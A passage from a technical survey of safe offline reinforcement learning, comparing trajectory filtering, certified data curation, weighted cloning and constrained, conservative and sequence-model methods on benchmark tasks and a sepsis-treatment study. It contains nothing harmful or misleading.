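This is usually positive at a step with a cost, because less cost remains after the violation. Unless the calculation also subtracts the step's own cost, the weights will favour the violation. That would fit the results on HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Ant, where weighting by exact future cost led to higher costs than plain cloning, though the results varied widely between training runs.

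A version that scores actions is closer to the methods of the earlier sections. For this version, Haroon and Fleming trained a value on the full cost labels and used a learned model of the environment to compare the possible actions in each state. The policies were within budget on five of the nine tasks, often with high reward. On Ant, for example, the policy earned a reward of 2881 at a cost of 5. But the costs on CarGoal2, PointGoal1 and PointGoal2 were still 39, 32 and 50.

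Sharper weights brought only one of these three tasks within budget. Haroon and Fleming had predicted in writing before the experiment that no temperature or ceiling they tested would do this for any of the three. The prediction failed on PointGoal1, where lowering the temperature from 3 to 0.1 reduced the cost from 30.5 to 16.4 and the reward from 17.5 to 10.8. On CarGoal2 and PointGoal2, the lowest costs were 29 and 42, both over budget. These two tasks are the best evidence for selecting whole runs, because the filter made them safe and none of the step weights did.

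Selecting shorter segments did not work either. Cloning only the truly safe segments kept just two of 15 tasks within budget. Soft weights cannot explain this failure, because each segment was either kept or discarded. Haroon and Fleming attribute it to breaking up manoeuvres that take many steps. Segments that end just before an accident, and so count as safe, may add to the problem.

### Certifying the selected runs

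Haroon and Fleming choose the threshold for their trajectory filter in a way that also limits the share of unsafe runs in the selection. They call the whole procedure certified safety curation. They draw 200 runs at random from the dataset and have each labelled as over or within budget. They then test progressively larger selections, starting with the top 15% of runs by score, then the top 20%, and so on up to the top 70%.

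For each selection, the method calculates the probability of seeing so few unsafe labels if more than 25% of the selected runs were unsafe. If this probability is at most 10%, the selection passes and the method tests the next one. It stops at the first failure and returns the last selection that passed. About 30 of the 200 labelled runs fall in the top 15%, so that selection passes if roughly four or fewer of them are labelled unsafe.

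The method has at most a 10% chance of certifying a selection in which more than 25% of runs are unsafe. This holds even if the score is poor, because the method fixes the score before drawing the 200 runs. A poor score only makes certification less likely. If even the top 15% fails, the method certifies nothing and returns a cautious selection whose size depends on a low estimate of the share of safe runs in the dataset.

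The guarantee can hold even when fewer than 90% of certificates are correct. Haroon and Fleming repeated the random draw 6,000 times per task to measure how often certificates were wrong. On PointGoal1, the method certified a selection in 65% of draws, and 7% of those certificates were wrong. On PointGoal2, it certified one in about 5% of draws, and every certificate was wrong. A certificate is therefore weak evidence on a task where the method rarely certifies a selection. Users can estimate how often it does so from the same 200 labels.

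More labels help only if the score can select a set of runs with few enough unsafe ones. On PointGoal1, a 90% chance of a certificate would require at least 360 labels. On Hopper, no number of labels would reliably produce a certificate, because even the top-scoring 15% of runs includes too many unsafe ones.

### Results on fifteen tasks

The method certified a selection on four of 15 tasks: HalfCheetah, Walker2d, CarGoal1 and PointGoal1. Its policies were within budget on 12 tasks when uncertified selections are included. The table compares these results with those of other methods and shows which labels each method needs.

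| Method | Safety labels | Tasks within budget |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory filter | 1,000 clip comparisons and 200 labelled runs | 12 |
| Cloning all safe runs | a label for every run | 12 |
| Classifier trained on labelled runs | 200 labelled runs | 11 |
| CDT | the cost of every step | 5 |
| CPQ | the cost of every step | 4 |
| COptiDICE | the cost of every step | 2 |
| Random selection of runs | none for choosing the runs | 1 |
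| Selection by highest return | none for choosing the runs | 0 |

CPQ is a value-learning method that treats unsafe actions as if they were missing from the data. Of the three methods with full cost labels, only COptiDICE clones with step weights, and the comparison includes neither FAWAC nor FISOR. The gap between 12 safe tasks and two to five therefore reflects many differences besides whether a method weights steps or trajectories. The filter's safety also came with lower reward. On HalfCheetah and Hopper, where both CDT and the filter were safe, CDT earned 2756 and 1457, compared with 2124 and 998 for the filter. On PointButton1, the filter's policy earned about zero reward.

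The clip comparisons added little, since a classifier trained on 200 labelled runs did almost as well. Their main advantage is that they leave those labels free for the certificate. All the labels came from DSRL's costs, so the experiments do not show how well human labellers would do. However, the rate of false certificates stayed at or below 10% with simulated errors in up to 30% of the comparisons.

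A certificate covers only the training data, not the resulting policy. On Swimmer, only 14.5% of the selected runs were unsafe, yet the policy's cost was 59 against a budget of 20. A policy trained on a larger selection with the same score had a cost of 15, so the first policy may have had too little data. The other two failures were on PointButton2 and PointCircle2, where even a policy cloned from all the truly safe runs exceeds the budget.

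Other algorithms can also train on the certified runs. When Haroon and Fleming retrained CDT on the certified selection, its cost fell from 36.9 to 6.8 on CarGoal1 and from 36.8 to 5.4 on PointGoal1. Its reward also fell by about three quarters. When the certificate allowed 40% unsafe runs instead of 25%, CDT exceeded the budget for at least one selection on every navigation task, while cloning was safe on 22 of 24 selections. Cloning averages over all the runs, while CDT imitates those with the highest returns, which are often unsafe.

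Weighting by return has the same problem. Within a certified selection, Haroon and Fleming sampled each run with probability proportional to exp(z), where z is the run's standardised return, limited to between −κ and κ. On HalfCheetah with κ = 2, this raised the reward from 2104 to 2271 with almost no cost. But the weighting can multiply the odds of drawing an unsafe run by up to exp(2κ). With κ = 1, a certified unsafe share of 25% could become 71%, so the certificate no longer gives useful protection. On Hopper, where the method does not certify a selection, keeping only the higher-return half of the selected runs raised the cost from 3 to 82.

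### SafeMIL: similar results at both scales

Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2025), in *SafeMIL*, compared the two scales directly and found little difference. SafeMIL learns a cost ĉ(s,a) between 0 and 1 in much the same way as the later method OSIL, but it compares groups of K clips instead of single ones, using their average total:

score = (1/K) Σ_τ Σ_t γ^t ĉ(s_t, a_t)

Larger groups make the comparison between non-preferred and unlabelled runs more reliable. If 20% of the unlabelled runs are good, a single randomly drawn run is good 20% of the time, while a group of eight contains at least one good run 83% of the time. On Swimmer, the policy's cost fell as the group size K increased, then levelled off.

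SafeMIL clones the unlabelled set with the trajectory weight

w(τ) = exp(−Σ_t γ^t ĉ(s_t, a_t) / β)

where β is a temperature. Such a weight becomes sharper as costs accumulate, which suits the corridor. Ignoring discounting and using the true costs, a typical mixed run of 1,000 steps has a total of 300, so with β = 10 its weight is e^(−30), or about one in 10 trillion. An expert run keeps a weight of 1.

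For comparison, Burnwal and colleagues gave each step the weight 1 − ĉ(s,a). On Swimmer and PointGoal1, both versions had similar reward and safety. One reason may be that the step weight can be close to zero. An action with a learned cost of 0.99 has 1/95 the weight of one with a learned cost of 0.05. The learned cost is also based on totals over many steps, so it can be high for behaviour typical of dangerous runs even before a violation occurs.

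The test also used data that were unusually easy to separate, because the unlabelled set mixed runs from the lowest-cost and highest-cost quarters and left out those in between. Haroon and Fleming used the full datasets. Even on those, step weights with a learned value stayed within the cost budget on Swimmer and PointGoal1, so the two papers do not conflict on these tasks. Burnwal and colleagues did not test CarGoal2 or PointGoal2, where selecting whole runs made the clearest difference.

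## What the dataset must contain

Weighting single steps or whole trajectories only shifts probability among actions that the behaviour policy already takes. Two properties of the data, support and coverage, therefore limit how safe and rewarding the learned policy can be.

### Support and coverage

Support is defined separately for each state. In the weighted-cloning identity, an action that has zero probability under the behaviour policy in a state keeps zero probability there, whatever its weight. An action with support can still be missing from the dataset. If the behaviour policy takes an action with probability 1 in 1,000 in some state, and the dataset contains 500 records from that state, there is a 61% chance that none of them contains the action.

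Coverage concerns everything a given policy would encounter. Suppose a safe route turns off the main road at one junction and turns again at a second. One recorded driver in 100 takes the first turn, and one in 100 of those drivers takes the second. Both turns have support, but only one run in 10,000 shows what happens after the second.

The standard measure of coverage is the concentrability coefficient. Ko, Tewari and Hong (2025), in *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage*, define it as a policy's largest visit ratio:

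C_π = max over all pairs of d_π(s,a) / d_D(s,a)

If a policy spends 10% of its time on a pair that makes up 1% of the data, the ratio for that pair is 10, so C_π is at least 10. C_π is 1 when the data come from the policy itself, roughly 10,000 for the route with two junctions, and infinite if the policy visits a pair that the data source never produces. If a fraction p of the runs comes from the policy and all runs are equally long, each pair's share of the data is at least p times its share of the policy's time, so C_π is at most 1/p. For example, if safe experts supplied 20% of the runs, their coefficient is at most 5.

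The amount of data needed grows in proportion to this coefficient. For tasks with a finite number S of states and no cost limit, *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (2026) cites a best possible rate of

S · C / ((1 − γ)³ ε²)

records, ignoring constants and logarithms. Here ε is the permitted loss in discounted return, and C is a slightly milder version of the coefficient for the best policy. With 1,000 states, C = 10, γ = 0.99 and ε = 10, the formula gives 100 million records. With C = 10,000, it gives 100 billion. These are worst cases, and a neural network that generalises between similar states may need far fewer. Even so, *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that coverage limits offline learning more often than the complexity of the model does.

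### Why covering one good policy can be enough

Some earlier guarantees required the data to cover every policy. *Adversarially Trained Weighted Actor-Critic for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) points out that this is impossible in safety problems, because it would mean collecting data from every dangerous state and action.

Pessimism removes the need for good data on every action. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) illustrates this with a program that makes a single choice between several actions, picking the one with the highest lower bound on its reward. Suppose a common action has an estimated reward of 0.70, give or take 0.05, and a rare one has 0.90, give or take 0.60. The lower bounds are 0.65 and 0.30, so the program picks the common action. Its choice can be worse than any given action by at most twice that action's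 margin of error. The guarantee is therefore useful if one good action has plenty of data, even if the data on the others is poor.

For cost, the cautious estimate is the upper bound. Suppose the limit is 0.1. The common action has an estimated cost of 0.08 ± 0.01, so its upper bound is 0.09 and it passes. A rare action with no recorded accidents might have an upper bound of 0.30, so it fails. The same reasoning extends to whole policies, so in theory it is enough for the data to cover one policy that is both safe and good. If the data cover no safe policy, no policy passes. A safe policy whose cost equals the limit can also fail, because its upper bound exceeds the limit. Guarantees therefore usually require a safety margin or permit a small violation.

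*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that Rashidinejad and colleagues proved a finite coefficient for the optimal policy is necessary and sufficient for offline learning. According to the survey, if the coefficient is infinite, no algorithm can guarantee a better result than the behaviour policy. This can be true only in the worst case, because a pessimistic method can still match a nearly optimal policy that the data cover.

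Whether a dataset is sufficient also depends on how the program represents values. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (2026) proves that partial coverage can be insufficient for efficient learning even when the program can represent the optimal values exactly and the result of every value update.

### Fast unsafe runs and slow safe runs

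A dataset can contain many safe runs and many rewarding ones without covering a policy that is both safe and rewarding. Suppose half the recorded cars drive a circuit at 30 km/h with no cost, and the other half drive at 90 km/h with a cost of 80 per run. The best safe policy would hold 60 km/h. The only records at 60 come from the fast cars accelerating near the start. Because speed is part of the state, the dataset doesn't contain the state of a car at 60 halfway round, and the visit ratio there is infinite.

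The data cover a mixture of the two styles. Under a budget of 20, a policy could drive fast in a quarter of its runs and slowly in the rest, with an average cost of exactly 20 and a largest visit ratio of 1.5. But if every run has to be safe, the data cover only the slow style.

Runs are easier to combine when they pass through the same states. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025), a study of scheduling, notes that a complete optimal run is very unlikely to appear by chance. With four equally likely actions at each of ten steps, the probability is about one in a million. The individual steps of such a run are much more common, and value learning can join them where runs share a state. On randomly generated schedules, the best recorded solution had an average gap of 28% from the reference, while the learned policy's first attempt had a gap of 11%. *GAS* (2026) notes that sequence models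 such as CDT are worse at combining runs when most of them are poor.

### WSAC: weights in the value estimates

WSAC (Weighted Safe Actor-Critic), the method of Wei and colleagues, does not use its weights for imitation. It trains a policy, the actor, together with two value estimates, the critics, one for reward and one for cost. The weights enter the critics' error. For the reward critic f, this is

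max over w in W of |average of w(s,a) · (f(s,a) − r − γf(s',π))|

The expression in the inner brackets is how much the estimate disagrees with a record. If w is a policy's visit ratio, the weighted average is the average error over the state-action pairs that policy would visit. W is a set of candidate weight functions, and the error must be small under all of them. A critic that is accurate on most of the data but wrong on the pairs an important policy visits will therefore have a large error.

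Among the estimates that fit the data well, training favours the reward critic that makes the new policy look worst relative to the data and the cost critic that makes it look most expensive. The actor then maximises

f_r(s,a) − λ · max(0, f_c(s,a) − f_c(s,π_ref))

where π_ref is a reference policy, such as an existing controller or a clone of the data. The penalty applies only to actions that appear more costly than those of the reference policy. The multiplier λ is large and fixed, so there is no need to tune it against the estimated cost of each new policy.

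The data need to cover only the reference policy. Wei and colleagues measure this coverage by the root mean square of the visit ratios over the data, which is a milder measure than the largest ratio. In the earlier example, suppose the policy visits one pair 10% of the time, that pair makes up 1% of the data, and the policy visits all other pairs in proportion to the data. The visit ratios are then 10 for 1% of the records and 0.91 for the rest, so their root mean square is 1.35, while the maximum is 10.

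With N records, the policy's reward per step is at most about C/((1 − γ)√N) below that of the reference, where C is this milder coefficient. Its cost per step exceeds the reference's by at most a similar amount plus 1/((1 − γ)λ). Both bounds omit constants, logarithms and optimisation error. Halving the term in √N takes four times as much data. With γ = 0.99, limiting the term in λ to at most 0.01 per step requires a λ of at least 10,000. The proof assumes independent records, a finite set of actions, a W that includes the reference policy's visit ratios, and critics that can represent the values of every candidate policy.

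The behaviour policy can always serve as the reference, because all its visit ratios are 1. But then the guarantee is only that the new policy will be at most slightly worse than the data in reward or cost. If the average cost of the recorded runs is three times the budget, the new policy's average cost may be too.

Wei and colleagues tested a neural-network version of WSAC, for which the proof no longer holds exactly, on four DSRL tasks. It was the only method within budget on all four, with an average reward of 0.41 and an average cost of 0.51. Cloning only the safe runs gave an average reward of 0.38 and an average cost of 0.80, and exceeded the budget on PointPush. WSAC had the highest reward among safe methods on three tasks, but only by 0.01 or 0.02. On PointPush, plain cloning was also safe and had a higher reward than WSAC (0.13 versus 0.07).

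### A guarantee without a reference policy

Methods that adjust a cost multiplier during training usually estimate the cost of each intermediate policy. A dataset may not cover those policies even if it covers the final one. Wei and colleagues therefore conjectured that such methods require data that cover every policy.

Ko and colleagues avoid this requirement with a method that does adjust a multiplier, PDOCRL. Like COptiDICE, it starts from the linear programme over visit frequencies, so it never evaluates intermediate policies separately. They prove that both the loss in reward per step and the violation of the limit are at most about

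C* √(log(size of the function classes) / n)

where n is the number of records and C* is an upper bound on the optimal policy's largest visit ratio. Among the five constrained methods they compare, only PDOCRL has a guarantee under partial coverage, runs efficiently, and needs neither a reference policy nor the probabilities behind the data.

The assumptions are still demanding. The user must know C* in advance, and the candidate weight functions must include the optimal policy's visit ratios. The value functions must be able to represent the reward values of every candidate policy, as well as certain combinations of reward and cost. Ko and colleagues show that weakening this condition to cover only optimal values can lead to a wrong solution. Finally, some policy must keep its cost below the limit by a margin φ. Costs are never negative, so no policy can do this when the limit is zero, and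 the theorem does not apply unless the user first raises the limit.

*Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) gives a different guarantee for finite state spaces, which requires a dataset whose size grows with 1/(1 − γ)⁴. That factor is 100 million at γ = 0.99.

The theory relies on the dataset covering a good policy, but such coverage did not lead PDOCRL to find one on the eight BulletSafetyGym tasks. PDOCRL stayed within the cost budget on every task, with an average cost of 0.30, but its average reward was also only 0.30, compared with 0.52 for cloning the safe runs. On three tasks, its reward was close to zero or negative.

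Ko and colleagues also prove that weighted cloning can pick the wrong policy from a finite sample, even when the weights are good enough to identify the best policy from unlimited data. In their example, which has two states, two actions and two candidate policies, the probability of this error does not become negligible. In their experiments, a version that derived its policy from learned visit ratios averaged a reward of −0.22 and a cost of 1.96. CORSDICE also relies on weighted cloning but stayed within budget on DSRL, so the weakness is not universal.

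### How weighting shrinks the data

One reason for such failures is that uneven weights leave fewer records with any influence. The effective sample size measures this:

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

If 100 pairs all have the same weight, n_eff is 100. If one has a weight of 20 and the other 99 have a weight of 1, the weights sum to 119 and the sum of their squares is 499, so n_eff is 119²/499, or about 28. That one pair supplies 17% of the total weight. If its weight were 100, n_eff would fall to about 4.

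True visit ratios average 1 over the data, so the effective size is n divided by their mean square. This mean square is the square of WSAC's coverage coefficient. In the earlier example, the coefficient is 1.35, so the effective size is about 55% of the records.

The section on errors in the scores gives a calculation of this loss for weights that vary only through noise, but correct weights can cause it too. When good actions are rare, favouring them means learning from few examples, and a lower temperature makes this worse. The n_eff of a whole dataset can also be misleading, because weighted cloning compares actions within each state. If half the states have all their weights multiplied by 20, n_eff falls by almost half, although the ideal policy does not change.

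A high effective size is not evidence of safety either, because a dataset containing only crashes has the largest possible n_eff if every record has the same weight.

### Datasets with few safe runs

*OASIS* (Yao, Cen and colleagues, 2024) calls a dataset tempting if the policy that collected it gets more reward than the best safe policy, and conservative if that policy gets less reward and incurs less cost. It reports that weighting whole runs by reward and cost worked when the data had broad coverage but failed on a tempting dataset, and attributes the failure to a lack of the necessary data. The published weighting formula may also be wrong, because it gives more weight to runs whose cost is far above or far below the budget.

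Their method, also called OASIS, creates new data with a diffusion model, which generates short sequences of states for a requested reward and cost. One network infers the actions between those states, and others predict the reward and cost of each step. A constrained value-learning method then learns a policy from this data. The generated sequences can join parts of different runs, but their actions, rewards and costs are only as reliable as the networks that predict them. On one task, generated data less than 2% the size of the original dataset was enough to learn a good policy. Replacing the diffusion model with a simpler generator led to violations on five of six tasks.

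Yao and colleagues created tempting datasets by reducing the number of low-cost runs in the data for six BulletSafetyGym tasks. According to Koirala and colleagues, the procedure randomly removes 90% of the runs with a cost between 0 and 30. Koirala and colleagues set the budget to 20 and tested FAWAC-T on these datasets. Its weight, exp(−A_c/λ), leaves out reward because most of the remaining runs already have high reward.

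| Method | Average reward | Average cost | Tasks within budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | 0.71 | 2.71 | 0 of 6 |
| CDT | 0.63 | 2.44 | 1 of 6 |
| COptiDICE | 0.64 | 2.30 | 2 of 6 |
| CPQ | 0.34 | 1.51 | 2 of 6 |
| FISOR | 0.41 | 0.48 | 5 of 6 |
| OASIS | 0.55 | 0.53 | 6 of 6 |
| FAWAC-T | 0.56 | 0.46 | 6 of 6 |

CDT averaged a reward of 0.69 and a cost of 0.93 on the full datasets, so losing the low-cost runs made it perform much worse. The comparison is only approximate because the full-dataset figures are averages over three budgets.

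FAWAC-T's success shows that weighting can work on tempting datasets, which still contain a tenth of the original low-cost runs. If these runs made up 30% of the original data, they make up about 4% afterwards. The bound on the coefficient of a policy that behaves like them rises from 3.3 to about 24 but stays finite. The datasets therefore test weighting under thin coverage. If every safe run were removed, the weights might have nothing to favour.

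FAWAC-T and OASIS are hard to rank. OASIS earned more on four of the six tasks, and FAWAC-T's slightly higher average comes from DroneRun, where it earned 0.57 and OASIS earned 0.13. The OASIS figures are identical to those Yao and colleagues published, and the two papers normalise reward differently, so the 0.01 gap between the averages means little. FAWAC-T also depends on the user recognising that the data are tempting. On a conservative dataset, weights that ignore reward would make an already conservative policy more conservative.

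### Datasets with few violations

Real datasets may have the opposite problem, since people try not to collect dangerous data. If every recorded cost is zero, every cost value is zero too. FAWAC's cost term then vanishes, and FISOR has no violations to learn from, so it can't tell where its feasible region ends. States from which a violation is unavoidable look as safe as any others.

*Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* calls such states safe yet infeasible. Its method, PROCO, uses a large language model to turn a written description of the safety rule into a cautious cost function, then checks and refines that function against the recorded data. It also learns a model of how states change, which helps it find the infeasible states. On datasets with only safe samples, adding PROCO to existing methods improved their safety by more than 400%. Safety scores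 therefore need either some recorded violations or another source of information about what a violation is.

### When safe runs produce an unsafe policy

Even a large set of safe runs may not be enough to train a safe policy. The policies that Haroon and Fleming cloned from all the runs within budget were safe on 12 of 15 tasks. The table gives the costs on the other three.

| Task | Budget | Cost of the cloned policy |
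|---|---|---|
| PointButton2 | 25 | 32.9 ± 2.6 |
| PointCircle2 | 25 | 44.2 ± 20.9 |
| Swimmer | 20 | 37 ± 31 |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals over five training runs. Only PointButton2's range lies entirely above the budget, so the other two failures are less certain.

Haroon and Fleming offer two explanations: some selected runs were barely within budget, which leaves no room for error, and cloning is imperfect. None of their selections worked on PointButton2 or PointCircle2, so they conclude that neither dataset contains a usable safe subset. On Swimmer, a different selection produced a safe policy, so the data were adequate. The safe runs in PointButton2 may also cover only the easy random layouts, while the policy faces difficult ones too.

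### Guarding states as well as actions

A policy limited to recorded actions can still reach states that are not in the dataset. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (Yan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem in the treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doses that each appear in the records can together bring a patient into a condition that the records do not contain, where predictions about further treatment are unreliable.

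OGSRL learns a classifier, called a guardian, that draws a tight boundary around all but a small share of the recorded state-action pairs. It also learns a model of how patients respond, and trains the policy inside that model. Each step outside the boundary adds 1 to a total that must stay under a limit. A separate limit covers medical danger, defined as blood oxygen saturation below 92% or urine output below 0.5 millilitres per kilogram per hour. This second limit is needed because familiar treatments can still be harmful, while the first restricts unfamiliar treatments even if they look harmless.

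Yan and colleagues used data from 18,923 intensive-care stays, divided into four-hour steps. The policy chose doses of intravenous fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. Conservative Q-learning, which lowers the estimated value of unfamiliar actions, still led to many states outside the data. Adding the guardian kept the states close to those in the data and raised agreement with clinicians' decisions from 79% to 91%.

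The full method had an estimated mortality of 1.38%, compared with 6.32% for the clinicians. The 1.38% is a prediction, because nobody treated a patient with the policy. Adding the guardian to conservative Q-learning raised its estimated mortality from 4.86% to 5.53%. This might mean worse treatment, or the lower figure might have relied on states where the estimate was unreliable.

The theory gives little assurance at this scale. The published bound on the guardian's errors implies that six records can be enough for 95% confidence in a boundary around 15-dimensional data, which is implausible. Its exponent squares the number of records, whereas the usual inequality of this kind squares the permitted error instead and would require about 600 records. The experiments also use a different classifier from the one in the proof. A second bound, on the patient model, can require an impractical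 amount of data. With 13 state variables and two doses, halving the distance over which the model averages similar patients multiplies the data needed for the same sampling error by 2²⁸, or about 270 million.

### Checks before training

Plotting each run's total reward against its total cost is a useful first step. A cluster of high-reward runs above the budget suggests a tempting dataset, and a cluster of low-cost, low-reward runs suggests a conservative one. If both clusters appear with nothing between them, the data probably do not cover a compromise. The share of runs that are both safe and high-reward gives a rough idea of coverage. With 12 such runs in 1,200, the coefficient of a policy that behaves like them could be as high as 100. Where costs are unlabelled, one can estimate the share of safe runs from the random sample of labelled runs used in certified curation.

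The dataset should also contain several examples of each kind of safety violation, including the steps that led up to it. Runs that end in a risky situation need a longer recording or a judgement from someone who knows the system.

The safe runs may have had easier starting conditions. One can test this by training a simple classifier to predict from the starting state alone which runs will be safe. If the classifier succeeds, comparing safe and unsafe runs from similar starting states reduces the resulting bias.

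Distances between records help to find gaps in the dataset. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* reports nearest-neighbour distances for its datasets, along with measures of state-action coverage and run quality, and Yan and colleagues use similar distance and density methods to approximate support. One can set aside some of the safe runs and measure the distance from each of their states to the nearest state in the remaining safe runs. Large distances near known hazards suggest that the policy will have to extrapolate there. The variables need to be scaled appropriately, since a small difference in steering may matter more than a large one in position.

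Once the scores are available, the effective sample size can be calculated before any policy training. It should be calculated for the whole dataset and for separate regions of the state space, especially those near hazards. Consecutive steps of one run are too similar to count as independent evidence, so adding up the weights by run also helps. If two or three runs hold most of the weight near a hazard, the policy will learn its behaviour there mostly from those runs.

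## Comparison with constrained and conservative methods

The main alternatives to weighted cloning fall into three groups. Constrained methods adjust a policy until its estimated cost is within the budget. Conservative methods use pessimistic estimates for actions that are not in the data. Sequence models learn how recorded runs vary with total reward and cost, then try to produce a run with the totals the user requests.

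### One problem, two ways to solve it

Constrained methods usually start from a problem that Zheng and colleagues write as

maximise average V_r(s)  subject to  average V_c(s) ≤ κ  and  D(π‖π_β) ≤ ε

FAWAC solves a version of this problem one state at a time. With a cost multiplier λ and a temperature τ, its ideal policy is

π*(a|s) ∝ π_β(a|s) · exp((Q_r(s,a) − λQ_c(s,a)) / τ)

The formula uses action values instead of advantages, which multiplies all the weights in a state by the same factor and so leaves the policy unchanged. Weighted cloning trains a network π_θ to minimise D(π*‖π_θ), for which recorded actions are enough. A constrained method can instead maximise

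average of Q_r(s,a) − λQ_c(s,a) over the actions of π_θ, minus τ · D(π_θ‖π_β)

This quantity equals −τ · D(π_θ‖π*) plus a constant, so its ideal policy is also π*. But the average is now over actions sampled from the network, some of which may not appear in the data.

The order of the two policies in the divergence also affects how well a simple network performs. In the earlier example of drivers who pass an obstacle on either side, weighted cloning with a single bell curve centres the curve on the obstacle. Minimising D(π_θ‖π*) centres it on one side, because this divergence heavily penalises any probability placed between the two routes. Weighted cloning therefore needs a more flexible model, such as a diffusion model, in cases where a bell curve is enough for the other method.

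### BCQ-Lag: adjusting the cost multiplier during training

BCQ-Lag builds on BCQ, which Fujimoto and colleagues proposed as a remedy for extrapolation error. BCQ imitates the recorded actions with a generative model, shifts the imitations slightly and picks the one with the highest estimated value. BCQ-Lag subtracts λ times the estimated cost from that value and updates the multiplier as training proceeds:

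λ ← max(0, λ + η(V_c − κ))

The multiplier rises while the estimated cost exceeds the budget and falls otherwise, at a speed set by η.

This process can oscillate. Suppose driving fast gives a reward of 10 and a cost of 30, driving slowly gives a reward of 4 and no cost, and the budget is 10. The best policy drives fast a third of the time, for an average reward of 6. But a policy that always picks the action with the higher score drives only fast when the multiplier λ is below 0.2 and only slowly when λ is above 0.2, so λ swings around 0.2. When training stops, the policy's cost is either three times the budget or zero. Exponential weights avoid this because they change the policy gradually as λ changes. If the data contain both styles equally often and the temperature is 1, the policy drives fast a third of the time when λ is about 0.223.

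Xu, Zhan and Zhu (2021), in *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give another reason for instability. If the data contain unsafe actions, a policy may have to move away from the data to meet the cost limit. In a related method with one multiplier for staying close to the data and another for meeting the cost limit, the two multipliers rose in turn until reward hardly mattered. BCQ-Lag did better, but its learning curves still zigzagged.

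The multiplier also responds only to estimated cost, so it can fall to zero while the policy is unsafe.

### Conservative Q-learning and CPQ

Conservative Q-learning lowers the estimated reward value of the policy's actions and raises that of the recorded ones. It adds to the usual squared error a penalty equal to α times the difference between the two averages. Setting the derivative to zero gives

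Q(s,a) = y(s,a) − (α/2) · (π(a|s)/π_β(a|s) − 1)

where y is the ordinary target, such as r + γQ(s',a'). With α = 0.1, an action that the policy takes half the time but that makes up 1% of the data loses 2.45. An action that is equally common in both keeps its value. The penalty discourages the policy from chasing overestimated rewards, but it takes no account of cost.

A safe version could raise estimated costs in the same way. Xu and colleagues reject this because it would also penalise actions that the data cover well. For example, if an action makes up a fifth of the data and the policy always takes it, its estimated cost would rise by 2α.

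Their method, CPQ, first tries to identify the unfamiliar actions. It trains an autoencoder on the recorded pairs and flags an action when its code lies far from those of typical actions. The loss for the cost value then includes a term that raises the cost of flagged actions, and the strength of this term grows until their average cost reaches 1.5 times the limit. For reward, CPQ uses the update

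Q_r(s,a) ← r + γ · 1(Q_c(s',a') ≤ κ) · Q_r(s',a')

An action over the limit therefore contributes nothing to the value of earlier steps. The policy maximises Q_r with the same filter.

For example, suppose the cost limit is 10. Braking has a reward value of 6 and a cost value of 4, and accelerating has a reward value of 12 and a cost value of 15. Swerving, which no recorded driver tried, has an estimated reward value of 14 and an estimated cost value of 2. Ordinary value learning picks swerving. Conservative Q-learning lowers the reward estimate for swerving and may pick accelerating. CPQ raises the cost estimate for swerving to about 15, sets the reward values of swerving and accelerating to zero because both exceed the limit, and picks braking.

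A value of zero is pessimistic only if rewards are never negative, as Xu and colleagues assume. If braking were worth −2, CPQ would rank a forbidden action above it. The filter also cannot rank actions in a state where every action exceeds the limit, because it values them all at zero. FISOR handles such states with a separate rule that favours lower hazard.

The theory limits CPQ's estimated cost in every recorded state to κ, but the true cost can be higher if the estimate is wrong. The gap in reward value is at most 4γ/(1 − γ)³ · G · √δ, where δ bounds the squared error of the value updates and G depends on coverage. With γ = 0.99, G is at least 0.1, so even δ = 10⁻⁶ gives a bound of at least about 400. If rewards are between 0 and 1, no value can exceed 100, so the bound is uninformative.

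Xu and colleagues tested CPQ on three simulated robots, with motor torque as the cost and data drawn equally from a safe policy and an unsafe one. CPQ stayed within the cost limit and earned more reward than BCQ-Lag. It also adapted to other limits, though each new limit requires retraining on the same data.

### CDT and B2R: asking for a safe run

CDT labels each recorded step with the reward and the cost still to come. A run with a total reward of 50 and a total cost of 8 starts with the labels 50 and 8. If the first step brings a reward of 2 and a cost of 1, the next labels are 48 and 7. The model learns to predict the recorded action from the recent states, actions and labels. To run the policy, the user sets the first pair of labels, say 60 and 10, and subtracts each reward and cost as it occurs.

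CDT requires no value estimates for unseen actions, but the user has to choose both a target reward and a target cost, and the data may contain no run with that combination. According to *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, CDT handles this by giving some safe, low-reward runs a higher reward label. If the user then sets a target reward that is too high for the target cost, the model should imitate a safe run.

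Su, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that few runs have a cost close to any particular budget. A request for a cost of 10 draws mainly on those few runs, although a run with a cost of 3 would also be acceptable. Their method, B2R, discards all runs over budget and shifts the cost labels of the others:

new label = old label + (κ − C(τ))

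B2R relabels each step of a run with the budget minus the cost so far, which is the same quantity the model receives when deployed. With a budget of 10, the label for a run with a total cost of 3 starts at 10 and ends at 7. B2R is therefore a form of safe cloning in which the policy also takes recent history, a requested reward and the unused part of the budget as input.

In tests on nine tasks, removing the shift raised the cost on nearly all of them but did not change the reward. Removing the filter also raised the cost and made training runs vary more. The main version of B2R works for one budget. Su and colleagues offer a version for several budgets, but only as a proof of concept.

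Their safety guarantee assumes that the model implicitly plans a cost at least δ/2 below the budget and predicts each step's cost with an average error of at most σ. The probability of staying within budget is then at least

1 − exp(−(δ − σH)² / (2H · C_m²))

where H is the number of steps and C_m the largest cost of one step. With 1,000 steps, costs of at most 1 and a budget of 20, δ cannot exceed 40, because a planned cost cannot be negative. Even with perfect predictions, the guaranteed probability is then only 55%. A companion bound puts the average cost at or below κ − (δ − σH), which the assumptions do not support. If predictions are nearly perfect and the planned cost is κ − δ/2, the actual cost will also be about κ − δ/2, which is above the bound.

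### DRCORL: switching between gradients

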